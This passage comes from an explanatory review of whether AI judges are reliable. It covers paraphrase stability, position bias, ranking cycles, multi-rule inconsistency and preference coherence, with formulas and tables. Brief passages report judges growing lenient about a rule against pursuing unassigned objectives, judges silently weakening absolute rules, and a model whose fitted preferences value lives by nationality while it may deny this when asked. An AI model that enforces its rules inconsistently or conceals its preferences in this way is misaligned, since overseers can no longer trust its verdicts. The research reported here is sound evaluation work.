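Vivid language had no more effect than a plain paraphrase. Emphasising values roughly doubled the number of changed verdicts, but the researchers wrote those versions to favour the option the model had originally rejected. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" could become "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator who saw only one description could reasonably reach a different decision about removing the post. Some of the changes therefore look like sensible responses to new information, although the high rate for ordinary paraphrases is harder to excuse.

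### Stable judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small models that run on a local computer. Each model scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama's scores correlated less closely with the human average (0.275, compared with 0.340 for Qwen).

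The two correlations are too close, given the sample size, to show that Qwen ranked the answers better, but its scores were closer to the human average. They were off by a mean of 18.6 points, compared with 27.7 for Llama. Both judges were too generous, Llama by 23 points and Qwen by 9.5. The annotators agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. These results show that a judge can repeat the same mistake very reliably, but results from two weak models can't establish that repeatable judges are generally worse.

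The item response theory study measures stability and agreement with people separately. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the text takes the student's place, and each version of the judge's instructions acts as a question. The probability that a text scores at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

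where θ is the text's estimated quality, α is how sharply the instructions separate better texts from worse ones, and βₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or higher. The researchers made small changes to the instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and let α and β vary with each version while θ stayed the same.

When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the relevance of summaries, their stability did not show which was closer to human raters. GPT-4o passed the stability test, with a variation of 5% between versions against a limit of 10%, but the gap in estimated quality between its top-rated and bottom-rated summaries was 1.55 times the gap for human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the test, at 25%, but its gap was 0.96 times the human one. On a second measure of closeness to human judgment, the two models tied.

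### When a reliability score describes the test set

Some statistics that look like measures of a judge's reliability depend mainly on the texts it scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with KR-20, a measure from traditional exam theory of how well the items on a test hang together. For a checklist of K yes-or-no items, the formula is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

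where pⱼ is the share of texts that satisfy item j and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the texts are all about equally good, s² is small and KR-20 is low, however accurate the judge.

Zhu built short science answers so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. The judge made errors on 4.7% of the items. Its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that value is not evidence of poor grading. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Two other borrowed statistics were also disappointingly low for a flawless judge, at 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85.

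The same problem affects part of the item response theory study, which requires at least 70% of the variation in a judge's scores to reflect real differences in quality. Zhu objects that this share also depends on how varied the texts are, so a low figure doesn't prove that a model is unfit to judge. Repeating one prompt doesn't help, because it measures only random variation under that prompt. To learn about the judge itself, a tester needs either correct verdicts or several wordings of the instructions, and only the second is available when nobody knows the correct verdicts.

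### What averaging repairs and what it hides

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie, or asking a person to decide, whenever the verdict flips. Suppose the judge would pick answer X with probability s if order had no influence, but picks it with probability s + b when X comes first and s − b when X comes second. Averaging over both orders gives s, which removes the bias.

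Swapping the order leaves in s any preference for a property of the answers themselves, such as length, because a judge that favors long answers favors them in either position. Averaging also can't show which answer is better if the judge chooses by position alone. For a judge that always picks the first answer, s is one half for every pair, so every corrected result is a tie.

Taking a majority over repeated runs has a similar limit, because it only identifies the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for the majority to match the judge's 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

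Averaging over several wordings reduces errors that vary with the wording. If those errors are independent and equally large, averaging over n wordings divides their variance by n, while an error common to every wording stays at full size. Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of combining their five versions, using the correlation with human scores:

| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five | Only items with a majority verdict | Majority verdict, or the average if there is none |
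|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging scores across wordings helped on all three datasets. The researchers didn't test whether asking five times with one wording would have helped as much, so some of the gain may have come from repetition. Keeping only the items on which more than half the wordings agreed produced the highest correlations, but apparently by leaving out the difficult items. When the researchers put those items back with an average score, the correlation fell below that of simple averaging on two of the three datasets. On tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of the items had no majority score.

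Summary figures can hide this instability. On each dataset, the best of the five wordings improved on the original's correlation with human scores by no more than 0.02, even though verdicts on individual items often differed between wordings. Summary figures may be enough for someone comparing the average quality of two models, but a student whose essay passes under one wording and fails under another has more reason to ask how often individual verdicts changed.

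## Are an AI judge's rankings transitive?

Swapping the order of two essays or rewording the question tests one comparison at a time. A judge can pass both tests on every pair of essays and still produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three essays is consistent with all three verdicts.

With a cycle, the choice of procedure decides the winner. In a knockout, two essays meet first and the winner meets the third:

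| First comparison | Second comparison | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

Suppose a judge prefers essay A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the winner of the first comparison then faces the remaining essay, the essay left out of the first comparison always wins. Comparing every essay with a fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on the baseline. If the baseline is B, A comes first and C last, but if the baseline is A, C comes first and B last. People dispute whether a cycle is always a mistake in matters of taste, but it is a practical problem for anyone who needs a ranking.

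### Counting cycles

The standard measure dates from 1940, when M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith proposed it as a test of human judges. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to AI judges. The judge compares every pair among n items and must name a winner each time. If item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cycles is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

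The first term counts all the possible groups of three items, or triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with sᵢ wins does this in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting these leaves only the cycles. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares T with the largest number of cycles possible:

ζ = 1 − 24T/(n³ − n) if n is odd

ζ = 1 − 24T/(n³ − 4n) if n is even

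A judge with no cycles gets 1, and a judge with as many as possible gets 0.

Suppose a judge compares five essays, which win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. There are ten triples, and the sum in the formula for T is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, so 10 − 8 = 2 of the triples are cycles. Five essays can produce at most five cycles, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Tossing a coin for each verdict would do almost as well. The three verdicts in a triple have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so coin tosses would produce an average of 2.5 cycles among the ten triples, and two or fewer 47% of the time. Longer lists give a more informative result, because the average coefficient for coin tosses falls from 0.5 with five items to 0.09 with 30.

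The coefficient also doesn't show which places in the ranking are in doubt. In the example, one essay beats all the others, so the cycles don't affect first place. If the essays had won 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons, the coefficient would again be 0.6, but only last place would be settled.

### True cycles and broken ties

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles in AI judges' preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. The researchers instead took three models at a time and had the judge compare all three pairs of answers to each instruction. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities the judge gave each answer. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are long out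 of date, but the experiment shows how much the cycle rate depends on how one counts cycles.

The hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts break transitivity. An average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, so this measure includes broken ties as well as cycles. A broken tie occurs when, for example, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

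The soft measure also considers how strongly the judge prefers each answer. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ)/(exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Under this model, any two of the win probabilities in a triple determine the third. Xu and colleagues calculate how far each observed probability is from the predicted one and average the result over the three pairs. The same calculation works for overall win rates. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. The model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It actually won 72% of the time, so the sizes of the preferences don't match even though the preferences don't form a cycle.

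The table gives the hard measure for four groups of three models. It also gives the results without the tie rule, where the researchers treated even the slightest leaning as a preference and so counted only true cycles.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
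| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

When violations involving ties are counted, GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on about 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. True cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were below 3% for both judges, so most of the difference between them came from violations involving ties. On the closest group, GPT-4-Turbo had more true cycles than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

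Position bias explains many of those ties, because averaging over both orders turns a verdict based on position alone into a tie. Order affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions.

Order mattered for GPT-4-Turbo too. For the closest group of models, swapping the order left all three of its preferences unchanged on 217 instructions, and only one of these showed a violation of transitivity. The other 588 instructions had 67 violations. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with unchanged preferences from 217 to 301, but violations also rose, from 68 to 153. A change that makes a judge less sensitive to order can therefore make its rankings less transitive.

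Intransitive ties are also weaker evidence of error than cycles, unless a tie means that two items are exactly equal. Suppose three essays deserve 70, 72 and 74 marks, and a judge measures each one perfectly but calls any difference below three marks a tie. The first essay ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first.

### Cycles in newer tests

Average cycle rates remain low in recent work, but cycles cluster on certain inputs. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles. But 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

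These figures are consistent because eight summaries form 56 triples, so a 2% cycle rate means about one cycle per document. That may be negligible when comparing the average quality of two systems' summaries, but not when ranking the summaries of a single document. On the worst document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples, three more than random verdicts would produce on average.

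Cycles also seem fairly rare when judges compare long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on questions that need a detailed explanation and reported cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are not directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's much lower ones, because *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out triples where the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. This keeps every cycle but only about a third of transitive triples, so as a share of all triples the rates would be roughly 2%, 4% and 6%.

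A much larger test, in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), used Jev, one of the models that rarely changed its answers to questions about legal documents. Jev compared every pair among 80 responses as part of a set of political science replications. Of the 82,160 triples of responses, 639 (0.8%) were cycles, which gives a coefficient of consistency of 0.97.

Jev's preferences were less consistent in strength than in direction. If a judge prefers A to B with a probability of 70% and B to C with a probability of 80%, one might expect it to prefer A to C with a probability of at least 80%. Jev preferred A to C in 98% of cases, but met this requirement for strength in 80%. Its probabilities were still useful for finding unstable verdicts. Swapping the order changed the winner 37% of the time when Jev gave its choice a probability below 50%, and in none of 12,103 pairs when the probability was above 95%.

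Closely matched answers are harder to rank consistently. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. They found about three times as much inconsistency when a single model had written all six answers as when six different models had. On the single-model set, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. That figure includes verdicts that changed when the order of the answers did, so it isn't a cycle rate. The inconsistency still matters for training, where a judge often has to choose between similar answers from the same model.

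Feng and colleagues attribute inconsistent rankings to "situational preference", in which the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. For example, it might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its organisation, and C to A for its style. Each choice could look reasonable on its own. When they had judges write down their criteria first, order effects fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

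### Cycles and repeatability

Pokharel and colleagues measured cycles within a run separately from agreement between runs, because a judge can pass one check and fail the other. A judge could avoid cycles by choosing a new ranking at random in each run, or it could repeat the same cycle every time.

In one study, three small open-weight models decided which of two people should get priority. Three of the four datasets came from homelessness services in St. Louis and the fourth from a hospital emergency department. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B had the most on three of them, yet on all four its final rankings varied least between runs. On those three datasets, someone who tested only for repeatability would have chosen the judge with the most cycles.

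These contradictions may be unfair to the people in the queue. If a judge ranks three households in a cycle, which one gets housing first may depend on how a program happens to resolve the contradiction.

A tester can estimate the cycle rate without comparing every pair of people on the list. Three people drawn from a random sample are also a random three from the whole list, so 435 comparisons among 30 people give an unbiased estimate for a list of hundreds. Pokharel and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same as they sampled more people, and took this as evidence about the kind of errors the models make. But with random sampling, the rate would stay about the same for any judge.

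### Making one ranking from contradictory verdicts

The usual remedy for intransitive verdicts is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models so that no single opponent can decide the ranking. The Bradley-Terry method then ranks the models by the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout, even though the researchers found no cycles in the models' overall win rates. Rankings can change with the baseline without a cycle because one model may do slightly better than another against a weak opponent and slightly worse against a strong one.

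To see whether the tournament ranked models better, the researchers compared its ranking with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. After a correction for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% with AlpacaEval's baseline to 96.4% with the tournament. A full tournament of 20 models needs 190 pairings, compared with 19 when using a baseline. A version that matches each new model only with opponents of similar strength needs about five pairings per new model for a list of 20, and it gave nearly the same results.

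The Bradley-Terry model always returns rankable strengths, so it hides cycles. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts that each wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the others. Anyone who sees only the fitted strengths would conclude that the judge had no preferences.

Another repair reverses the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Gupta and Kumar tried this and compared the results with a ranking based on human scores. The repaired ranking agreed with the human one more closely than a count of wins did for one judge, less closely for another and equally well for two. The repair made almost no difference, since each change amounted to one pair of systems swapping places.

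Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, paraphrased each MT-Bench question four times, had GPT-5 compare 20 models' answers to every version, and kept the versions with the fewest short cycles. The average distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the reverse. The method helped in five of eight subject categories, but for the humanities the distance rose from 0.044 to 0.061. Questions with few cycles may also be the ones where some models' answers are obviously better, in which case the filter partly selects questions that are easy to judge.

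### When scores contradict comparisons

Scoring each essay separately avoids cycles, because ordering by number is always transitive. But a judge may give essay A a higher score than essay B and then prefer B when it sees them together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this score-comparison inconsistency. The term also covers cases where the scores are equal but the judge prefers one answer, and cases where the scores differ but the judge declares a tie.

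With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 23.3% of pairs were inconsistent in one of these ways. The five-point scale is part of the problem. Suppose the judge gives essay A a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives essay B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both essays get a 4, even though the judge's probabilities favor A.

The TrustJudge method uses the average score instead of the most likely one, which gives A 4.4 and B 3.6. It also has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, and converts the scores back. This reduced the inconsistencies to 14.9%. The remaining contradictions can't all come from rounding.

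For comparisons, TrustJudge adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives X a 70% chance of being better and Y a 20% chance when X comes first, but gives X 40% and Y 50% when Y comes first, with the remaining 10% going to a tie each time. The usual method records a tie because the winner changed with the order. TrustJudge picks X because its total is 110, compared with 70 for Y. The share of small groups of answers with a transitivity violation fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

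Much of this improvement may come from declaring fewer ties, since most of the original violations involved them. The method also increased agreement with human-checked verdicts by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the judge. But the researchers counted a tie as wrong whenever the checked verdict named a winner, which favors any method that breaks ties.

### Training on verdicts without cycles

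A model trained on another judge's verdicts can learn that judge's contradictions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max and looked for groups of answers linked by cycles of preferences. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking. They then trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

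Training on the filtered data instead of all the data reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%. Deleting a random 20% of the verdicts made little difference, so the reduction depended on which verdicts were removed.

These percentages look high next to the cycle rates above because they measure the share of answers that are part of a cycle, not the share of triples that are cycles. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first. All seven are then part of a cycle, so this measure gives 100%, although only five of the 35 triples are cycles. Ties can also cause answers to be counted.

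Consistency improved, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Counting wins doesn't show which verdicts are good. If the original judge usually prefers longer answers, the filter may delete the few verdicts in which the judge correctly preferred a shorter one.

### The judge that ranks by length

The imaginary judge that always picks the longer answer, which passed the repeat and swap tests, never produces a cycle either. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If no two essays have the same length, the judge's coefficient of consistency is 1. If it also scores essays by their word count, its scores always match its comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

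A milder version of this may explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo produced so few true cycles despite being a poor judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that once they had averaged out position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, determined its verdicts and kept them transitive. More recent judges also tend to choose longer answers. When GPT-4o disagreed with people in Jahan and colleagues' test, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.

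Xu and colleagues' results suggest that length bias harmed AlpacaEval's ranking more than relying on one baseline did. With one baseline and no correction for length, the ranking had a correlation of 81.4% with Chatbot Arena. Replacing the baseline with a full tournament raised the correlation to 85.4%, while keeping the baseline and correcting for length raised it to 95.0%.

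## Do verdicts on related questions of value fit together?

A judge whose rankings contain no cycles can still contradict itself when it answers different questions about the same thing. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A parent asked a chatbot whether melatonin, a sleep aid, was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice. When the researchers showed it the same reply with 57 rules, including that one, it found no breaches.

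Liao and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency. Let C be a set of rules c₁, …, c_K, and let s be the exchange that the judge has to assess. The judge says whether s breaks the rules, and "yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. One request covers the whole set and produces the verdict Y(C). Separate requests cover each rule alone and produce the verdicts Y(c₁), …, Y(c_K). The judge is inconsistent on s if

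Y(C) ≠ max{Y(c₁), …, Y(c_K)}

The verdict on a set of rules should equal the highest verdict on any single rule, assuming that breaking one rule breaks the set. If the verdicts on three rules are 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means the rule is broken, the verdict on all three together should be 1.

The researchers tested six judges on 500 exchanges between people and chatbots, making every request five times and averaging the results. The 57 rules were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules chosen at random, and on 40–80% with all 57.

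Part of this rise may occur because more rules give a judge more chances to err at random. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a breach of each rule 2% of the time, at random, whether it sees the rule alone or with others. On exchanges that break no rules, it would be inconsistent about 8% of the time with two rules and 43% of the time with 57, even though it always read the rules the same way.

The results for individual rules are stronger evidence. Depending on the judge, the rate of reported breaches differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules. In almost all of these cases, the judge was more lenient when given the full set. Random errors would not produce such a consistent difference. Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as a rule about being concise, but all six judges also became more lenient about a safety rule against pursuing objectives other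 than the ones given.

The judges contradicted themselves because they applied the same rule differently when other rules surrounded it, not simply because they were bad at combining verdicts. In one version of the test, they had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving one on the whole set, and the overall verdict almost always matched the ones they had just written.

### Changing the judge or the rules

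Making judges work through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two others, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the whole set of rules agreed with its original verdicts on the individual rules. On new exchanges, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. The researchers note that they could just as well have trained the individual verdicts to match the overall one. That might have produced an equally consistent but more lenient judge, and the consistency check gives no reason to prefer either judge.

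The researchers also rewrote the rules without changing the judge. In their procedure, RuleForge, one model looks for exchanges on which different readings of the rules lead to different verdicts, and another revises the rules to remove the ambiguity while keeping their purpose. They ran the procedure ten times and kept the two best results. The new rules made the judge consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges where it had been inconsistent, while about 4% of exchanges changed from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions added exemptions and stated which rules take priority.

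### Reading a rule in the light of the others

A lawyer might object that the judges made no mistake. Courts read a statute as a whole and prefer interpretations that make its provisions compatible, so a rule can properly have a different effect when it is read with other rules.

Another case that Liao and colleagues describe gives this objection some support. A user who felt "buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot told them to switch seats immediately. GPT-OSS-120B classed this reply as a breach when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour. When given all 57 rules, including one about preventing imminent harm, it classed the reply as encouraging safe behaviour. Telling both people to stop driving would have been better advice, but the second verdict is at least defensible.

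If context can change what a rule requires, the check is less conclusive. Liao and colleagues accounted for some of this context by showing each rule with any rules it referred to and any instructions for interpreting the set. They also reply that legal systems settle such interactions openly. The US Constitution, for example, explicitly makes federal law override conflicting state law. An AI judge may settle them silently, and so weaken a rule its developers meant to be absolute.

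This reply doesn't establish which verdict is correct, but it suggests asking which other rule justified the exception. In the melatonin case, the reasoning the researchers quote mentions a possible missing disclaimer and concludes that "on balance" there were no major violations. That sounds more like an overall impression than an argument from another rule.

An AI judge that marks essays against a list of criteria raises the same problem. If failing one criterion is enough to fail the essay, a student's result may depend on whether the judge considers the criteria separately or together.

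### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Many questions of value have no rules to interpret. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that larger language models answer such questions more coherently. They collected 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which they preferred.

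The researchers tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because a model may choose differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible values, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers found the means and variances that best matched the observed choices, then used them to predict other choices.

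These predictions became more accurate as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

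Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. If a judge of value questions did the same, its verdicts would contradict the general principle it had stated.

The size of the exchange rate is less certain than its direction. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. Small errors in these curves can greatly change the exchange rate. For example, if a is 0.2, an error of 0.46 in b changes it tenfold.

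A model can also rank outcomes consistently while contradicting itself about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's preferences to six models and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. First, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to have no preference between them.

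Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model estimates that a person would pay up to $300 for one and $380 for the other. The second flight's price would then have to rise by $80 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model puts that increase at $40, its answers conflict. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to separate lasting conflicts from random variation, and still found large inconsistencies. No single set of dollar values could reproduce the answers. Similarly, a judge may give one essay 60 marks and another 80, yet describe the difference between them as slight. A tester who relies on the size of a score should therefore check more than the ranking.

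### Does an improved option win more often?

Philosophers often object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that the preferences should also carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A to B after someone improves A in the respect that made it attractive.

*Incoherent Values?* uses 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, with seven versions of each ordered from worst to best. In one example, the lowest version is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, the middle one is the original outcome, being happy for ten minutes, and the highest is the most intense happiness of the person's life. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, human reviewers picked out those that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 helped screen out sequences whose order was unclear.

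Each model then chose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. Let pₜ be the share of choices that version t wins against one of the alternatives. The model passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

This gives 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model. On average, the 16 models and settings passed 59.5% of the time, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, chose a person's happiness over saving an alligator from death less often when the happiness was the most intense of the person's life than when it only equalled their happiest moment so far. Yet when asked directly which of two versions of the same outcome was better, the models answered correctly 97.3% of the time.

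A sequence can fail this test without containing a cycle. A drop in one win rate from 50% to 45%, which is a change in one answer out of 20, is enough. On average, a curve without reversals accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates, so the models responded to the improvements in a fairly orderly way, but not reliably at every step.

Scores on this test can also be too high, because a flat sequence passes. A model that ignores every improvement and always chooses the same side would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates were notably flat, and with reasoning on, it showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of sequences. Flat win rates may be reasonable if the alternative is much better or much worse than all seven versions. A tester would need to look at the choices themselves to tell whether that is the case or the model is ignoring the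 improvements.

The results also cast doubt on a simple link between coherence and size:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it.

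*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) supports Mazeika and colleagues. When 20 models chose between tasks or questions, the more capable ones had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. However, a model that ranks a fixed list of options without cycles may still respond erratically when someone improves one of them slightly.

Ajayi and colleagues found the least coherence on some of the most contested subjects. Without reasoning, the models passed 38% of the time on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. If so, a judge may be least dependable on the questions people disagree about most. But the comparison rests on only three outcomes for personal freedom and four for life and species, so it needs a larger test.

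### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

Improving an outcome tests one value at a time, but moral judgments often involve conflicts between values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested whether five models' choices between moral wrongs were transitive. The wrongs violated seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's physical well-being, and care for their emotional well-being.

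Each question described two violations in a sentence each and asked which was morally worse. The researchers used six groups of examples, from most to least severe, and compared every pair of principles within each group. They asked each question in both orders and kept the orders separate. This produced 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. Instead of repeating questions, they read the probability that the model gave to each answer, and applied three tests:

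| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | One ranking agrees with the more probable answer on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive order | The same, with a probability of at least 90% on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of orders | The probabilities could come from choosing a ranking at random for each answer | 13 of 60 |

A set of verdicts can pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges C worse than A half the time. These verdicts fail the third test because every ranking the model uses must make A worse than C to fit the first two verdicts.

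Passing the first test in 60% of sets is far better than chance, because coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only about 0.2% of the time. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle, so some of the failed sets may have been nearly consistent. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

However, reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second least bad in the other.

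The researchers then averaged each model's answers across all six groups and both orders. Four of the five models now passed the first and third tests, and all four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But no averaged ranking matched the ranking in any individual set.

Averaging can create a ranking from answers that contain only cycles, as this invented example shows:

| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C |
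|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The first set contains a cycle, and the second contains the same cycle in reverse. Yet the averages rank A worst, then B, then C.

Averaging verdicts across both orders may reveal a preference that position bias had obscured. But Wasson and colleagues combined different examples as well as different orders. Human raters had also scored the physical harms as more severe than the acts of disloyalty in every group, so the shared ranking may reflect the choice of examples more than a ranking of principles.

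The study tested only models answering without reasoning, and judges that reason first may do better. Still, anyone using an AI judge for moral questions should check its answers for cycles before averaging them.

### One ordering or several?

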